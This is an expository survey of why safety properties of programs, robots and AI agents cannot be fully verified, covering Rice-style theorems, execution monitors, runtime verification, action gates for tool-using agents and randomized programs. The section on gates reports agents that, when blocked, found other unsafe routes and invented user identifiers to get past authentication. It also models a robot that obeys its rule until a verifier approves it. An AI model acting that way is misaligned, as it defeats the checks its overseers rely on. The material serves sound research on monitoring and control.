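By Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1, a rulebook can cover exactly the programs that break the safety rule, but none can cover exactly the programs that obey it. For confidentiality and response, no rulebook can cover exactly the programs that obey the rule or exactly the programs that break it. For each of these five impossible cases, the proof translates a program p and an input x into a new program.

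| Programs to confirm | What the new program does | If p runs forever on x | If p halts on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Runs p on x, then performs the forbidden act | It never acts | It acts |
| Confidential | Runs p on x, then publishes the secret bit | It publishes nothing for either secret | It publishes 0 or 1, depending on the secret |
| Leaking | If the secret is 0, publishes 0; if the secret is 1, runs p on x, then publishes 0 | It publishes 0 for one secret and nothing for the other | It publishes 0 for both |
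| Answering every input | On input n, runs p on x for n steps, loops forever if p has halted, and returns 0 otherwise | It answers every input | It fails on every n from some point on |
| Leaving some input unanswered | Ignores its input, runs p on x, then returns 0 | It answers nothing | It answers every input |

In each row, the new program belongs to the left-hand category exactly when p runs forever on x. An algorithm that could confirm membership in that category could therefore confirm every case in which a computation never halts, which no algorithm can do. The construction for safety, "run this computation, then do the forbidden act", comes from a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues on containing a superintelligence.

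Leaks can't be confirmed, partly because Pérez-Acle's observer has no clock. The observer sees which values a program publishes and in what order, but can't distinguish a program that has stopped from one that is still running. If one run has published a 0 and the other nothing, the second may just be slower. Leaks could be confirmed if the rule also forbade differences in timing, because an observer who counted steps could confirm any difference at a given step. But that rule would also forbid harmless programs that take longer with one secret than with the other.

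The response rule amounts to halting on every input, so it is a Pi-2 question. Pérez-Acle proved that the confidentiality rule is just as hard. The safety rule is only Pi-1, so a gatekeeper with correct answers to the halting problem could decide it for every program.

### A program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture

The safety construction also produces short programs that nobody knows how to classify. Pérez-Acle gives this one:

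```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes, perform the forbidden act
```

The program is safe if and only if every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742. A gatekeeper can easily read the program and run it for a long time, but this will not show whether it is safe. Goldbach's conjecture has no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

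The conjecture was still open in early December 2026. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), posted on 4 December, treats it as unproved. A problem list from an American Institute of Mathematics workshop on AI and number theory places it among problems that mathematicians generally consider out of reach of current methods.

Such judgements can quickly become outdated. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Like Goldbach's conjecture, the hypothesis can be stated as the claim that a certain search through the whole numbers never succeeds. A program that performs the forbidden act if that search succeeds was as hard to classify as the Goldbach program until that day, and is now provably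 safe.

A weaker form of Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Every prime qualifies, and so do numbers such as 8 and 12. In September 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved this version and that the proof checker Lean had accepted the proof. If we replaced "two primes" in the program with "two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors", the proof would certify that the modified program is safe.

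Such a certificate covers only the formal statement submitted. Karazoupis demonstrated this with a deliberately misworded Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture. It replaced an exact equality with a subtraction in which negative results count as 0, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied it for every even number from 6 upwards, even though they add up to only 6. The proof passed all six checks applied to it.

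If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a rulebook that lists the original program as safe is sound, but nobody would know that without a proof of the conjecture. Pérez-Acle's claim that no rulebook can certify the program unless someone proves the conjecture is therefore too strong if taken literally.

### Which rules about visible behaviour can be confirmed

The Rice–Shapiro theorem applies to programs that give at most one output per input. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 2 extends it to programs that can perform several visible acts on one input before returning an answer, or continue acting forever.

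A finite record gives the first few visible events on each of finitely many inputs. A program matches the record if its visible events on each of those inputs begin with the ones given. By Theorem 2, if a rule depends only on visible events, we can confirm that a program obeys it if and only if an algorithm can list finite records such that a program obeys the rule exactly when it matches at least one of them. The same theorem holds with "breaks" in place of "obeys".

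The proof follows the same two steps as before, but showing that further events never remove a program from the category takes more care. Suppose that program a belongs to the category, and that program b does everything a does and more, but does not belong. The new program reproduces a's events while it runs p on x in the background. If p halts, the new program cannot undo its earlier events, so it starts b from the beginning, hides as many of b's events as it has already shown, and shows the rest. An observer then sees exactly what b would have done, so the new program belongs only if p runs forever on x.

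The theorem explains the results for the three rules. A record that includes the forbidden act confirms that a program is unsafe, but no record can confirm that a program is safe, because the forbidden act may come next. A record can't confirm a leak either, because a program that has published 1 for only one secret may later publish 1 for the other, and a program that publishes 1 for both has not leaked the secret. Nor can a finite record confirm that a program responds to every input, because it covers only finitely many of them.

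Rice's corollary about properties of the silent program also applies to visible behaviour. Compliance with a nontrivial rule is therefore never confirmable if a program can obey the rule by doing nothing, as it can with any prohibition on visible acts. Compliance with a demand can be confirmable if finitely many events are enough to satisfy it permanently. "Publish a log entry on input 0" is such a demand, but "answer every input" is not.

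### A safe program that each rulebook misses

A rulebook for safe programs is sound if it never certifies an unsafe one. By Theorem 1, every sound rulebook misses some safe programs. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, we could add those as exceptions and get a sound rulebook that misses none.

Pérez-Acle's Proposition 3.10 shows how to write one of the missing programs. By the recursion theorem, a program can contain the rulebook's checking procedure and apply it to its own text:

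```
q, on input 0:
    for c = 0, 1, 2, ...
        if the rulebook accepts c as a certificate that q is safe,
            perform the forbidden act
```

If the rulebook certified q, q would find the certificate and perform the forbidden act, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies q. This means q's search never succeeds, so q never performs the forbidden act and is safe.

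In standard programming systems, the text of q consists of the checking procedure plus a fixed amount of code for the search and the self-reference, so if the procedure is n bits long, q is n + c bits long, where the constant c does not depend on the rulebook. In an acceptable system where building a value into a program is less efficient, q may be longer, but its length is at most some computable function of n.

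The proposition covers all five categories in the table of reductions. For confidentiality, q publishes the secret if it finds a certificate that q is confidential. For leaks, q publishes 0 if the secret is 0, and if the secret is 1, it publishes 0 only after finding a certificate that q leaks. A rulebook of programs that leave some input unanswered omits q if q returns 0 only after finding a certificate that q belongs in the rulebook.

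The argument needs a small correction for programs that answer every input. Pérez-Acle's q searches for a certificate, loops forever if it finds one and is meant to return 0 otherwise. But an unlimited search that finds nothing never ends, so q would never return 0. The argument works if q tries only the first n possible certificates on input n. If a certificate existed, q would loop forever on every sufficiently large input, and the rulebook would be unsound. So no certificate exists, and q returns 0 on every input.

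Anyone who knows that a rulebook for safe programs is sound can infer that q is safe and add q to the rulebook, but there is then another safe program that the new rulebook does not cover.

The figure of n bits is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest safe program that a rulebook misses. A rulebook of a million bits misses a safe program of about a million bits, but it may also miss programs of a few lines, such as the Goldbach program if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

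## Systems that interact without end

Rice's theorem concerns programs that take an input and may return an answer. A web server or a robot's control program responds to one input after another for as long as it is switched on. It should never halt, and its behaviour is the set of its interactive runs, which are the endless sequences of inputs and outputs.

Systems that interact without end usually have to respond on time, so the classical theorem does not hold for them. Suppose a robot works in cycles, each cycle finishes within a fixed number of steps, and only finitely many inputs are possible in a cycle. The property "outputs 7 in the first cycle, whatever the input" depends only on behaviour, and some robots have it while others don't. Yet we can decide it by running the robot's program for one cycle on each possible input. Some properties of total programs are decidable for the same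 reason.

The usual proof of Rice's theorem fails for interactive systems at two points. The proof constructs a program t that first runs p on x, so t may never respond, whereas a robot must respond in every cycle. If p halts, t then behaves like another program, but nobody can build a machine that starts as a vacuum cleaner and continues as a delivery drone.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour of Robots*, therefore looked for a separate proof. In their model, an observer reads a robot's program and watches it interact with other robots. They proved that if robots have unlimited memory, no algorithm lets the observer decide, for every robot, whether it will always obey a given nontrivial set of rules. For robots with limited memory, they proved that no deterministic method can do this, algorithmic or not.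 The model makes some special assumptions, such as a list of exceptional situations in which one robot's message to another depends only on the recipient's program, state and surroundings. A year later they published a simpler model and a closer counterpart to Rice's theorem.

### A model of robots that never halt

*Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) models a robot that repeats a single cycle. In each cycle, the robot reads signals from its input ports, computes, and writes signals to its output ports. The signals come from a finite set, and each cycle has a fixed limit on the number of instructions. The robot's surroundings, which its earlier actions may have changed, determine the next input.

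A robot may also output nil, which means it does nothing visible in that cycle. An idle robot outputs nil forever, but it can compute internally, a few steps per cycle. All idle robots behave alike, whatever they compute. They take the place of the silent program in the proof of Rice's theorem.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen assume only that a robot can be combined with an idle one in two ways, not that any two robots can be combined. In one combination, the robot idles until an internal computation finishes and then starts working, and in the other, it works until the computation finishes and then idles forever. The robots also need either unlimited memory or an outside computer that runs the computation and signals when it finishes.

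A property P divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a robot has P if all its possible runs are acceptable. P is regular if it meets two conditions:

1. If a run is unacceptable, it remains unacceptable when any finite period of idling comes before it.
2. If a run that consists only of idling is unacceptable, it remains unacceptable when any finite period of activity comes before it.

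Under the first condition, behaviour that is a violation remains one if the robot waits first. Under the second, if idling forever is a violation, it is still a violation whatever the robot did beforehand.

### Undecidability for robots

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove that no algorithm can decide a nontrivial regular property for all robots (Theorem 1). Suppose an algorithm D decides such a property P. For any program p and input x, we can write a robot m that has P exactly when p runs forever on x. Running D on m would then decide whether p halts on x, which no algorithm can do for every p and x.

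In the first case, idle robots have P. Since P is nontrivial, some robot N lacks it. Let m be this robot:

```
m, in each cycle:
    if p has not yet halted on x:
        simulate one more step of p on x
        output nil
    otherwise behave like N, starting afresh
```

If p runs forever on x, then m always idles, so it has P. If p halts, m idles for a finite time and then behaves like N. Some run of N is unacceptable, and by the first condition it is still unacceptable after the idling, so m lacks P. (This step takes for granted that N can still meet the same inputs after the delay.)

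In the second case, idle robots lack P, so we choose a robot N that has it:

```
m, in each cycle:
    if p has not yet halted on x:
        simulate one more step of p on x
        respond as N would
    otherwise output nil
```

If p runs forever on x, then m behaves like N and has P. If p halts, m idles from then on. Some run that consists only of idling is unacceptable. By the second condition, the earlier activity doesn't change this, so m lacks P.

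Each m stays within the time limit because it simulates only one step of p per cycle. Running D on m would therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof also gives the stronger result that no algorithm can confirm compliance with a nontrivial regular property for every robot that complies. This follows because in both cases m has P exactly when p runs forever on x, which is not semi-decidable. For ordinary programs, the stronger result holds only for some properties, such as those that the silent program has. For robots, it holds for every nontrivial regular property because a robot that has behaved acceptably for any length of time can still go wrong.

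### What the regularity conditions exclude

"Outputs 7 in the first cycle" is decidable, so it can't be regular. It fails the second condition, because idling forever is unacceptable but outputting 7 and then idling forever is acceptable. "Does nothing in the first ten cycles" fails the first condition, because a robot that acts in its third cycle would comply if it idled for ten cycles beforehand. We can decide this property too, by simulating ten cycles on every sequence of inputs.

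The property "eventually does E", where E is some visible action, also fails the second condition. It is undecidable, because a robot can idle while it simulates p on x and do E only if p halts. But if every sequence of inputs is possible, an algorithm can confirm compliance by trying n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each n, it simulates the robot on every input sequence of length n and answers yes if the robot does E in all of them.

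We need to show that such an n exists for every robot with the property. The finite input sequences on which the robot has not yet done E form a tree, in which each sequence branches into its one-step continuations. The set of signals is finite, so each sequence has finitely many branches. König's lemma states that an infinite tree with finite branching at every point contains an endless path. Such a path would be an endless input sequence on which the robot never does E, which the property rules out. The tree is therefore finite, and any n greater than the length of its longest sequence works.

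The argument fails if a single input can be any whole number. A robot could then receive a number k, simulate p on k and do E if p halts. It would do E in every run exactly when p halts on every input, which is a Pi-2 question and not semi-decidable.

The table assumes a finite set of inputs that can arrive in any order.

| Requirement on every run | Regular? | Decidable? | Can an algorithm confirm compliance? |
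|---|---|---|---|
| Never do E | yes | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | yes | no | no |
| Eventually do E | no | no | yes |
| Do nothing in the first ten cycles | no | yes | yes |

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider it easy to see that acting ethically and acting legally are regular properties, but this depends on the rules. Suppose a legal code requires every robot to register once with an authority. Idling forever breaks the code, but registering and then idling may comply, so compliance fails the second condition. Compliance may still be undecidable. If the code also forbids some act, we can write a robot that registers, simulates p on x and commits the forbidden act if p halts. But Theorem 1 doesn't cover such codes, so each needs its own reduction.

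### Verifiers that question the robot

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's Theorem 2 covers verifiers that both read a robot's program and test the robot. In each round, the verifier chooses an input that could occur in the robot's environment and observes the response. After finitely many rounds, it answers yes or no to whether the robot has P. The robot has access to the verifier's progress and verdict. The theorem states that if P is regular and nontrivial, no such verifier is right about every robot, even if the verifier is not an algorithm.

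The proof uses a robot that complies with P unless a verifier approves it. If idle robots have P, this robot idles until it is approved and then behaves like a robot that lacks P. Otherwise, it behaves like a robot that has P until it is approved and then idles forever. If the verifier approves the robot, the robot then violates P, so the verdict is wrong. The proof also requires verifiers to be consistent, so a verifier that rejects a robot in one session must reject it in every session, whatever inputs the verifier chooses. If the verifier rejects this robot, the robot is therefore never approved and always complies with P, so the verdict is again wrong.

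Wiedermann and van Leeuwen acknowledge that this requirement is quite strong. Ordinary testing doesn't meet it, because one set of test inputs may expose a fault that another set misses. But whether a robot has P depends on all of its runs, so a verifier that is right in every session must give the same verdict in every session. Requiring perfect accuracy therefore already requires consistency. The theorem does not rule out a tester whose "yes" means only that the robot passed the tests it was given.

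The assumption that the robot learns the verdict matters more. Without it, the robot could still work out an algorithmic verifier's verdict by simulating the verifier on its own program, but it couldn't do this for a verifier that relied on correct answers to the halting problem. If any sequence of inputs can occur, such a verifier could decide "never does E" for every robot that doesn't see its verdict, because "never does E" is then a Pi-1 property. Theorem 2 therefore rules out non-algorithmic verifiers only if the robot can react to their verdicts.

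### Treating an agent as a partial function

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a shorter argument for undecidability, for agents that choose actions in response to observations and may choose at random. In Lemma 12.3, Majumdar encodes an agent as a partial function from a task description and a string of random bits to the full history of the interaction. Because the random bits are part of the input, the function has at most one output for each input. From this, Majumdar concludes in Lemma 12.4 that Rice's theorem applies directly, so every nontrivial semantic property of agents is undecidable. Majumdar uses this result to argue that no agent can certify its own general intelligence.

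The encoding shows that every agent computes a partial function. But Rice's theorem also requires the opposite translation, from Turing machines into agents, which Majumdar doesn't provide. Without it the theorem can fail, as it does for Friedberg's numbering.

The gap is serious because Majumdar's agents must obey a resource budget, which can limit computation, memory and time. If the budget allows n steps of computation per task, an agent can read at most n random bits. For a task whose first observation is fixed, we can therefore decide whether the agent's first action is "left" with probability greater than one half by running it on each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits and counting how often its first action is "left". This property is semantic and nontrivial, so its decidability contradicts Lemma 12.4.

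Undecidability can return if the budget grows with the task. As in Rice's argument about programs that always halt, an agent given task number n could run p on x for n steps and fail only if p has halted. But this doesn't settle the question for Majumdar's definition of general intelligence, which allows failure on a small share of tasks. An agent that fails only from the billionth task onwards might still qualify.

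Wiedermann and van Leeuwen avoid the problem by limiting only the number of steps in each cycle. Over an endless run, their robots can complete any computation that halts.

### Stopping a run before it breaks a rule

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's theorems concern judging everything a robot might ever do. They don't rule out "ethical governors", components that keep a robot from acting unethically while it operates, although the two conclude that they do. A governor needs only to detect a forbidden action when the robot is about to take it. Whether anyone can specify unethical actions precisely enough is a separate question.

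Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what such a component can enforce. An execution monitor watches a program's steps and terminates the program if it is about to break a rule. The monitor sees only the run so far, and Schneider derived three consequences from this:

- The rule must judge each run separately, without reference to what the program would have done in other runs.
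- If a finite run breaks the rule, every continuation of it must also break the rule, because the program might stop before it can make amends.
- Every run that breaks the rule must do so after finitely many steps.

These three conditions describe safety properties, so a monitor can enforce only safety properties. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and terminates the program if it tries to send a message in the second state.

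Restrictions on who may use which files are also safety properties. A ban on information leaks isn't, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different. The rule that no user should be denied a resource forever isn't one either, because a user who is still waiting might get it later. Adding a maximum waiting time makes this rule a safety property, because a single wait that is too long breaks it.

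Not every safety property is enforceable, so Mahesh Viswanathan added the condition that an algorithm must be able to decide whether each finite run is allowed. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) proved in their own model that the policies meeting all four conditions are exactly the Pi-1 properties of programs, those whose violation an algorithm can confirm. They also found that this class is still too large, for two reasons.

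First, a monitor must not break the rule when it intervenes. One that can only terminate programs can't enforce the rule "never terminate".

The second reason is that a monitor may detect a violation too late. Suppose a service lends a resource to a program and can't take it back. When the program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. A monitor should block the signal if the first program might use the resource again, but no algorithm can always determine whether it might. The monitor can detect a later use as it happens, but by then two programs may have access to the resource.

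### Changing the program instead of judging it

Hamlen and colleagues compared monitoring with static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and with rewriting, which changes it before it runs. A rewriter must always finish, and the program it produces must obey the rule. If the original program already obeyed the rule, the new one must also be equivalent to it, under a definition of equivalence chosen in advance.

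| Rule | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| Never write to a disk's boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| Behave as if a secret file did not exist | no | no | yes |
| Halt on at least one input | no | no | no |

A monitor can enforce an undecidable property, such as the rule about the boot sector. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever write there, but a monitor can check the program's next step for each input symbol it might read, and stop the program if that step would write there.

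The rewriter changes the program so that every directory listing the program receives omits the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and all others now comply. The rewriter does not determine which kind of program it was given. Checking compliance would require comparing a program's behaviour on two different inputs, which is harder than any Pi-1 question.

The last rule in the table is semi-decidable, but even a rewriter can't enforce it if "equivalent" means halting on the same inputs. Suppose some rewriter could. For any program M, we can write a program M′ that takes a number i and an input y and runs M on y for i steps. M′ halts if M has halted by then, and loops forever otherwise. The rewritten version of M′ obeys the rule, so it halts on some pair (i, y), which we can find by search. We then run M on y for i steps. If M halts, it halts on at least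 one input. If it doesn't, M′ loops on that pair while its rewritten version halts, so the two aren't equivalent. M′ must then have broken the rule, which means that M halts on no input. The rewriter would let us decide whether any program halts on at least one input, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

Hamlen and colleagues proposed, as a correction to the earlier account, that the policies a monitor can actually enforce are those that are both Pi-1 and enforceable by a rewriter. A rewriter can enforce such a policy by inserting the monitor's checks into the program.

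### When a monitor can reach a verdict

Some monitors only report on a run, without intervening. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define three possible verdicts for such a monitor: "true" if every continuation of the run so far has the property, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. Researchers call a property monitorable if a monitor can reach a definite verdict on it often enough to be useful, but they disagree about how often that is.

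*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) ranks the possible requirements on a monitor. Verdicts must always be correct, final and based on a finite part of the run. The strictest requirement adds that every run must eventually get a verdict of true or false. If finite runs count as well as endless ones, only trivial properties meet it. The empty run, in which nothing has happened yet, either has the property or lacks it, so the monitor must give a verdict at once. Because that verdict is final, it applies to every run.

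This resembles Rice's theorem but has a different cause. Rice's theorem limits algorithms that can read the program, whereas here the monitor lacks information about the future, and more computing power wouldn't help. If only endless runs count, some nontrivial properties do meet the strictest requirement, such as "the first event is a success".

A weaker requirement is that the monitor detect either every violation or every run that has the property. It can detect every violation of "failure never occurs" and every run that satisfies "success eventually occurs". It can do neither for "failure never occurs and success eventually occurs". A run with neither event violates this property, but the monitor can never report the violation, because a success may still come. Nor can it confirm that a run with a success has the property, because a failure may still come. The monitor is still useful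 because it can report a violation as soon as a failure occurs, so at any point in a run, some continuation leads to a verdict.

For other properties, a monitor can never reach a verdict. One example is "recovery occurs only finitely often", because any finite run can continue with no more recoveries or with endlessly many. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) gives the example "every request is eventually granted". A user who sees "?" can't tell whether a verdict may still come, so the paper divides "?" into more informative verdicts. The request rule is also regular, so no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether it will always obey the rule, and a monitor can't determine from a run whether it has obeyed.

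A time limit makes the request rule monitorable, because a request left unanswered past the limit definitely violates the rule. According to *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026), the first studies of which timed properties are monitorable appeared only in 2025.

Knowing something about the system can also make a verdict possible. Bollig describes a system that repeats a normal event p for some finite time, produces either an event r or an error, and then produces only p forever. Without a model of the system, no monitor could ever confirm that "no error ever occurs". A monitor with a correct model can confirm it as soon as r appears, because no error can follow r.

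### Gates for tool-using agents

AI agents now send emails, transfer money and edit files through software tools, and many of these actions can't be undone. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which rules a gate can enforce by allowing, blocking or replacing each action before the agent carries it out. The gate must be sound, meaning the actions it lets through never break the rule, and transparent, meaning it never interferes with a sequence of actions that obeys the rule.

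Ray proved that if a rule allows at least one sequence of actions, a computable gate can enforce it exactly when the rule is a safety property and an algorithm can decide whether a finite sequence has already broken it. The algorithm may consult outside sources, for example to check whether a recipient is on an approved list, as long as those sources are always right. The gate enforces such a rule by blocking any action that would break it.

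The rule must be a safety property. If it weren't, some endless sequence of actions would break the rule even though every finite initial part of the sequence could be continued acceptably. At each step, the gate couldn't distinguish this sequence from an acceptable one, so transparency would force it to allow the next action. The gate would therefore let the whole sequence through and wouldn't be sound.

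"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a rule of this kind. Earlier theories considered monitors that hold back a payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate must allow or block the payment before then. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come.

A daily limit on transfers to each recipient is enforceable, and so is "send nothing after the user withdraws permission", but such rules can be hard to analyse. Ray showed that if a rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary set of rules would ever block anything. The question becomes decidable under further restrictions, including that counters only go up and are compared only with fixed limits. The memory needed then grows polynomially with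 the length of the rules. Ray's restricted language can still express both the transfer limit and the withdrawal rule.

The guarantee weakens when a gate has to rely on a fallible judge, for example to determine whether an email contains personal data. Ray tested 23 AI judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security. When Ray calibrated the judges to miss at most 5% of violations, every judge blocked everything. When the limit was 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

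Ray also ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without a gate. Attacks succeeded in 45 episodes without the gate and in 4 with a gate based on a 3-billion-parameter model. That gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so recordings of an agent without a gate are not enough to predict how well the gate will work.

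*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safety rules for agents, describes a similar problem. After a direct violation was blocked, models found other unsafe ways to reach the same goal, and some invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. The survey rates runtime monitors as the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, but notes that current ones give guarantees for only one or a few steps ahead.

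## Programs and environments that use chance

The proofs so far mostly concern deterministic programs and checkers, which do the same thing whenever they receive the same input. Either can also make random choices. Random choices by the checker do not change which properties are decidable, but several questions become harder when the program makes them.

### Checkers that flip coins

The recursion-theorem proof defeats a checker with a program that works out the checker's verdict and then does the opposite. An unpredictable checker might seem to escape this. Suppose that a checker R flips fair coins and, for every program, returns the right verdict on some property with probability at least 2/3. Otherwise it may return the wrong verdict or run forever. The following deterministic checker then decides the same property:

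```
D, on input p:
    for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
        run R on p for n steps with each of the 2^n strings of n coin flips
        if more than half of the strings lead to yes, output yes
        if more than half of the strings lead to no, output no
```

R can flip at most n coins in n steps, so the strings cover every possible run of that length. As n grows, the share of strings that lead to the right verdict rises towards the probability that R answers correctly, which is at least 2/3, so it passes one half at some n. The share that leads to the wrong verdict never exceeds 1/3. D therefore always stops with the right answer. By Rice's theorem, no such D exists for any nontrivial semantic property, so no such R exists either. A program can compute which verdict R returns more often than not, without predicting R's coins, and do the opposite.

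Any probability above one half would work in place of 2/3. One half is too low, because a checker that ignores the program and flips a coin is right about every program with probability one half.

Randomness doesn't make more properties semi-decidable either. Suppose a randomized procedure returns yes with probability above one half when a program has the property, and with probability at most one half when it doesn't. A deterministic procedure can simulate it on longer and longer sequences of coin flips, and answer yes once the sequences that lead to yes have a total probability above one half. This happens exactly when the program has the property, so the property was already semi-decidable.

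The argument applies only if R is reliable on every program, so it doesn't rule out a checker that is right about 99% of the programs people write and always wrong about the rest. R's coins must also be fair or have a bias that an algorithm can compute. If the digits of a coin's bias encoded the answers to the halting problem, a checker could estimate those digits by flipping the coin enough times, but nobody knows how to make such a coin.

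### Random bits as an extra input

Cryptographic programs use random bits to generate keys, and many algorithms use them to save time. Once we fix these bits, such a program is deterministic, so we can treat it as an ordinary program with two inputs, the usual input x and the string of random bits. *The Relativity of AGI* encodes agents in the same way.

An observer who runs a randomized program many times learns how often each output occurs, but not which coin flips led to it. It is therefore natural to define the program's behaviour as, for each input, the probability of each output and the probability that the program never halts. Under this definition, a program that prints 7 on heads and 0 on tails behaves the same as one that prints 0 on heads and 7 on tails.

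Any property of these probabilities is semantic, and the earlier reduction from the halting problem also proves Rice's theorem for it. For example, no algorithm can decide whether a program prints 7 with probability at least one half.

### Bounds on an expected outcome

*On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) places the main questions about randomized programs in the arithmetical hierarchy. It proves that each question is complete for its level, meaning that the question belongs to the level and every other question on the level reduces to it.

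The programs' variables hold non-negative numbers. The expected outcome of a variable v is its average final value, where runs that never halt count as 0. This average is the sum, over every string of flips after which the program halts, of the string's probability times the final value of v.

An algorithm can confirm that the expected outcome is greater than q. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it runs the program for k steps on every string of at most k flips and adds up the products found so far. No product is negative, so the sum never falls. If the expected outcome is greater than q, the sum passes q at some k, and otherwise it never does. "There is a k" puts the question in Sigma-1. It is complete for that level because the halting problem reduces to it:

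```
v = 0
flip a coin
if heads, set v to 1
if tails, run p on x, then set v to 1
```

The expected outcome is 1 if p halts on x and 1/2 if it doesn't, so it is greater than 1/2 exactly when p halts on x.

Upper bounds are harder to confirm, because the sum may still grow. The expected outcome is less than q if there is a positive margin d such that for all k the sum stays below q − d. The margin matters because a sum that approaches q without reaching it also stays below q forever. "There is" followed by "for all" puts the question in Sigma-2. To prove it complete, Kaminski and Katoen took any deterministic program Q, numbered its inputs, and wrote this program:

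```
v = 0
let i be the number of tails before the first head
let k be the number of tails before the next head
if Q halts on input i after exactly k steps, set v to 2^(k+1)
```

The flips give each i with probability 1/2^(i+1) and each k with probability 1/2^(k+1). If Q halts on input i, it does so after a fixed number of steps k. The large value of v cancels the small probability of drawing that k, so input i contributes 1/2^(i+1) to the expected outcome. An input on which Q runs forever contributes nothing. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, the expected outcome is 1 if Q halts on every input and less than 1 otherwise. Whether Q runs forever on some input is a Sigma-2-complete question, so "less than q" is Sigma-2-complete too.

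The same program shows that deciding whether an expected outcome equals a given value q is Pi-2-hard, because its expected outcome equals 1 exactly when Q halts on every input, which is a Pi-2-complete question. The problem is also no harder than Pi-2, because "equal to q" means "neither greater nor less than q".

### The probability of harm

These results apply to risk. We can modify a program to halt with v = 1 as soon as it does something harmful, and to leave v at 0 otherwise. The expected outcome of v is then the probability of harm.

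An algorithm can therefore confirm the claim "harm is likelier than 1%" whenever it is true. The proof for upper bounds relied on very large values of v, but a probability of harm, which cannot exceed 1, is just as hard to bound from above. Suppose a program does nothing with probability 99%, and otherwise draws an input i as above, runs Q on it and then does harm. The probability of harm is exactly 1% if Q halts on every input and less than 1% if it doesn't. As a result, no algorithm can confirm every true claim of the form "harm is less likely than 1%", and none can refute every false one.

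A slightly weaker claim, "the probability of harm is at most 1%", is the negation of "the probability of harm is more than 1%". An algorithm can therefore refute it whenever it is false, but no algorithm can confirm it in every case where it is true. The gatekeeper's safety rule is the same claim with 0% in place of 1%.

If we know that the program halts with probability one, we can confirm upper bounds. The probability of harm is then below 1% exactly when the probability of finishing harmlessly is above 99%, and the summing procedure can confirm that lower bound.

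### Stopping with probability one

Almost-sure termination means stopping with probability one. A program that flips a coin until it gets heads terminates almost surely, even though it could flip tails forever.

Kaminski and Katoen proved that almost-sure termination on a given input is Pi-2-complete. It is in Pi-2 because it holds exactly when, for every d > 0, there is a k such that the program halts within k steps with probability above 1 − d. To prove completeness, take a program that draws i by counting tails, as before, and then runs Q on input i. Every i has a positive probability, so a single input on which Q runs forever keeps the probability of halting below one. The program therefore terminates almost surely exactly when Q halts on every input, and deciding whether Q does so is itself a Pi-2-complete problem.

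For deterministic programs, "halts on every input" is harder to decide than "halts on x". For randomized programs, the two questions are equally hard, since almost-sure termination is Pi-2-complete both on one fixed input and on every input. A randomized program started on one fixed input can use coin flips to try all inputs of another program. Formally, almost-sure termination already begins with the quantifier "for every margin", and "for every input" merges with it.

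A program can also terminate almost surely and still take infinitely long on average. The standard example is the symmetric random walk that starts at position 1, moves up or down by 1 with equal probability at each step, and stops at 0.

Let h be the probability that the walk ever reaches 0 from 1. With probability one half, the first step leads to 0. Otherwise it leads to 2, and the walk must first get from 2 to 1 and then from 1 to 0. Each of these has probability h, so

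h = 1/2 + h²/2.

This rearranges to (h − 1)² = 0, so h = 1 and the walk stops with probability one. Suppose the average number of steps from 1 to 0 were a finite number T. The walk takes one step, and with probability one half it must then descend two positions, which takes 2T steps on average. So T = 1 + ½ · 2T = 1 + T, which is impossible, and the average is therefore infinite. About 0.8% of walks are still going after 10,000 steps and about 0.08% after a million.

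### Finite expected running time

The expected running time is finite if there is a bound c such that for all k the sum of the first k terms stays below c, where each term is the probability that the program is still running after a given number of steps. This puts the question in Sigma-2 for a given input. Kaminski and Katoen proved it complete with a program that waits for a long time whenever a simulation of Q halts:

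```
i = 0
for x = 0, 1, 2, ...
    simulate one more step of Q on input i
    if Q has now halted on input i:
        wait for 2^x steps
        add 1 to i and start Q afresh on the new input
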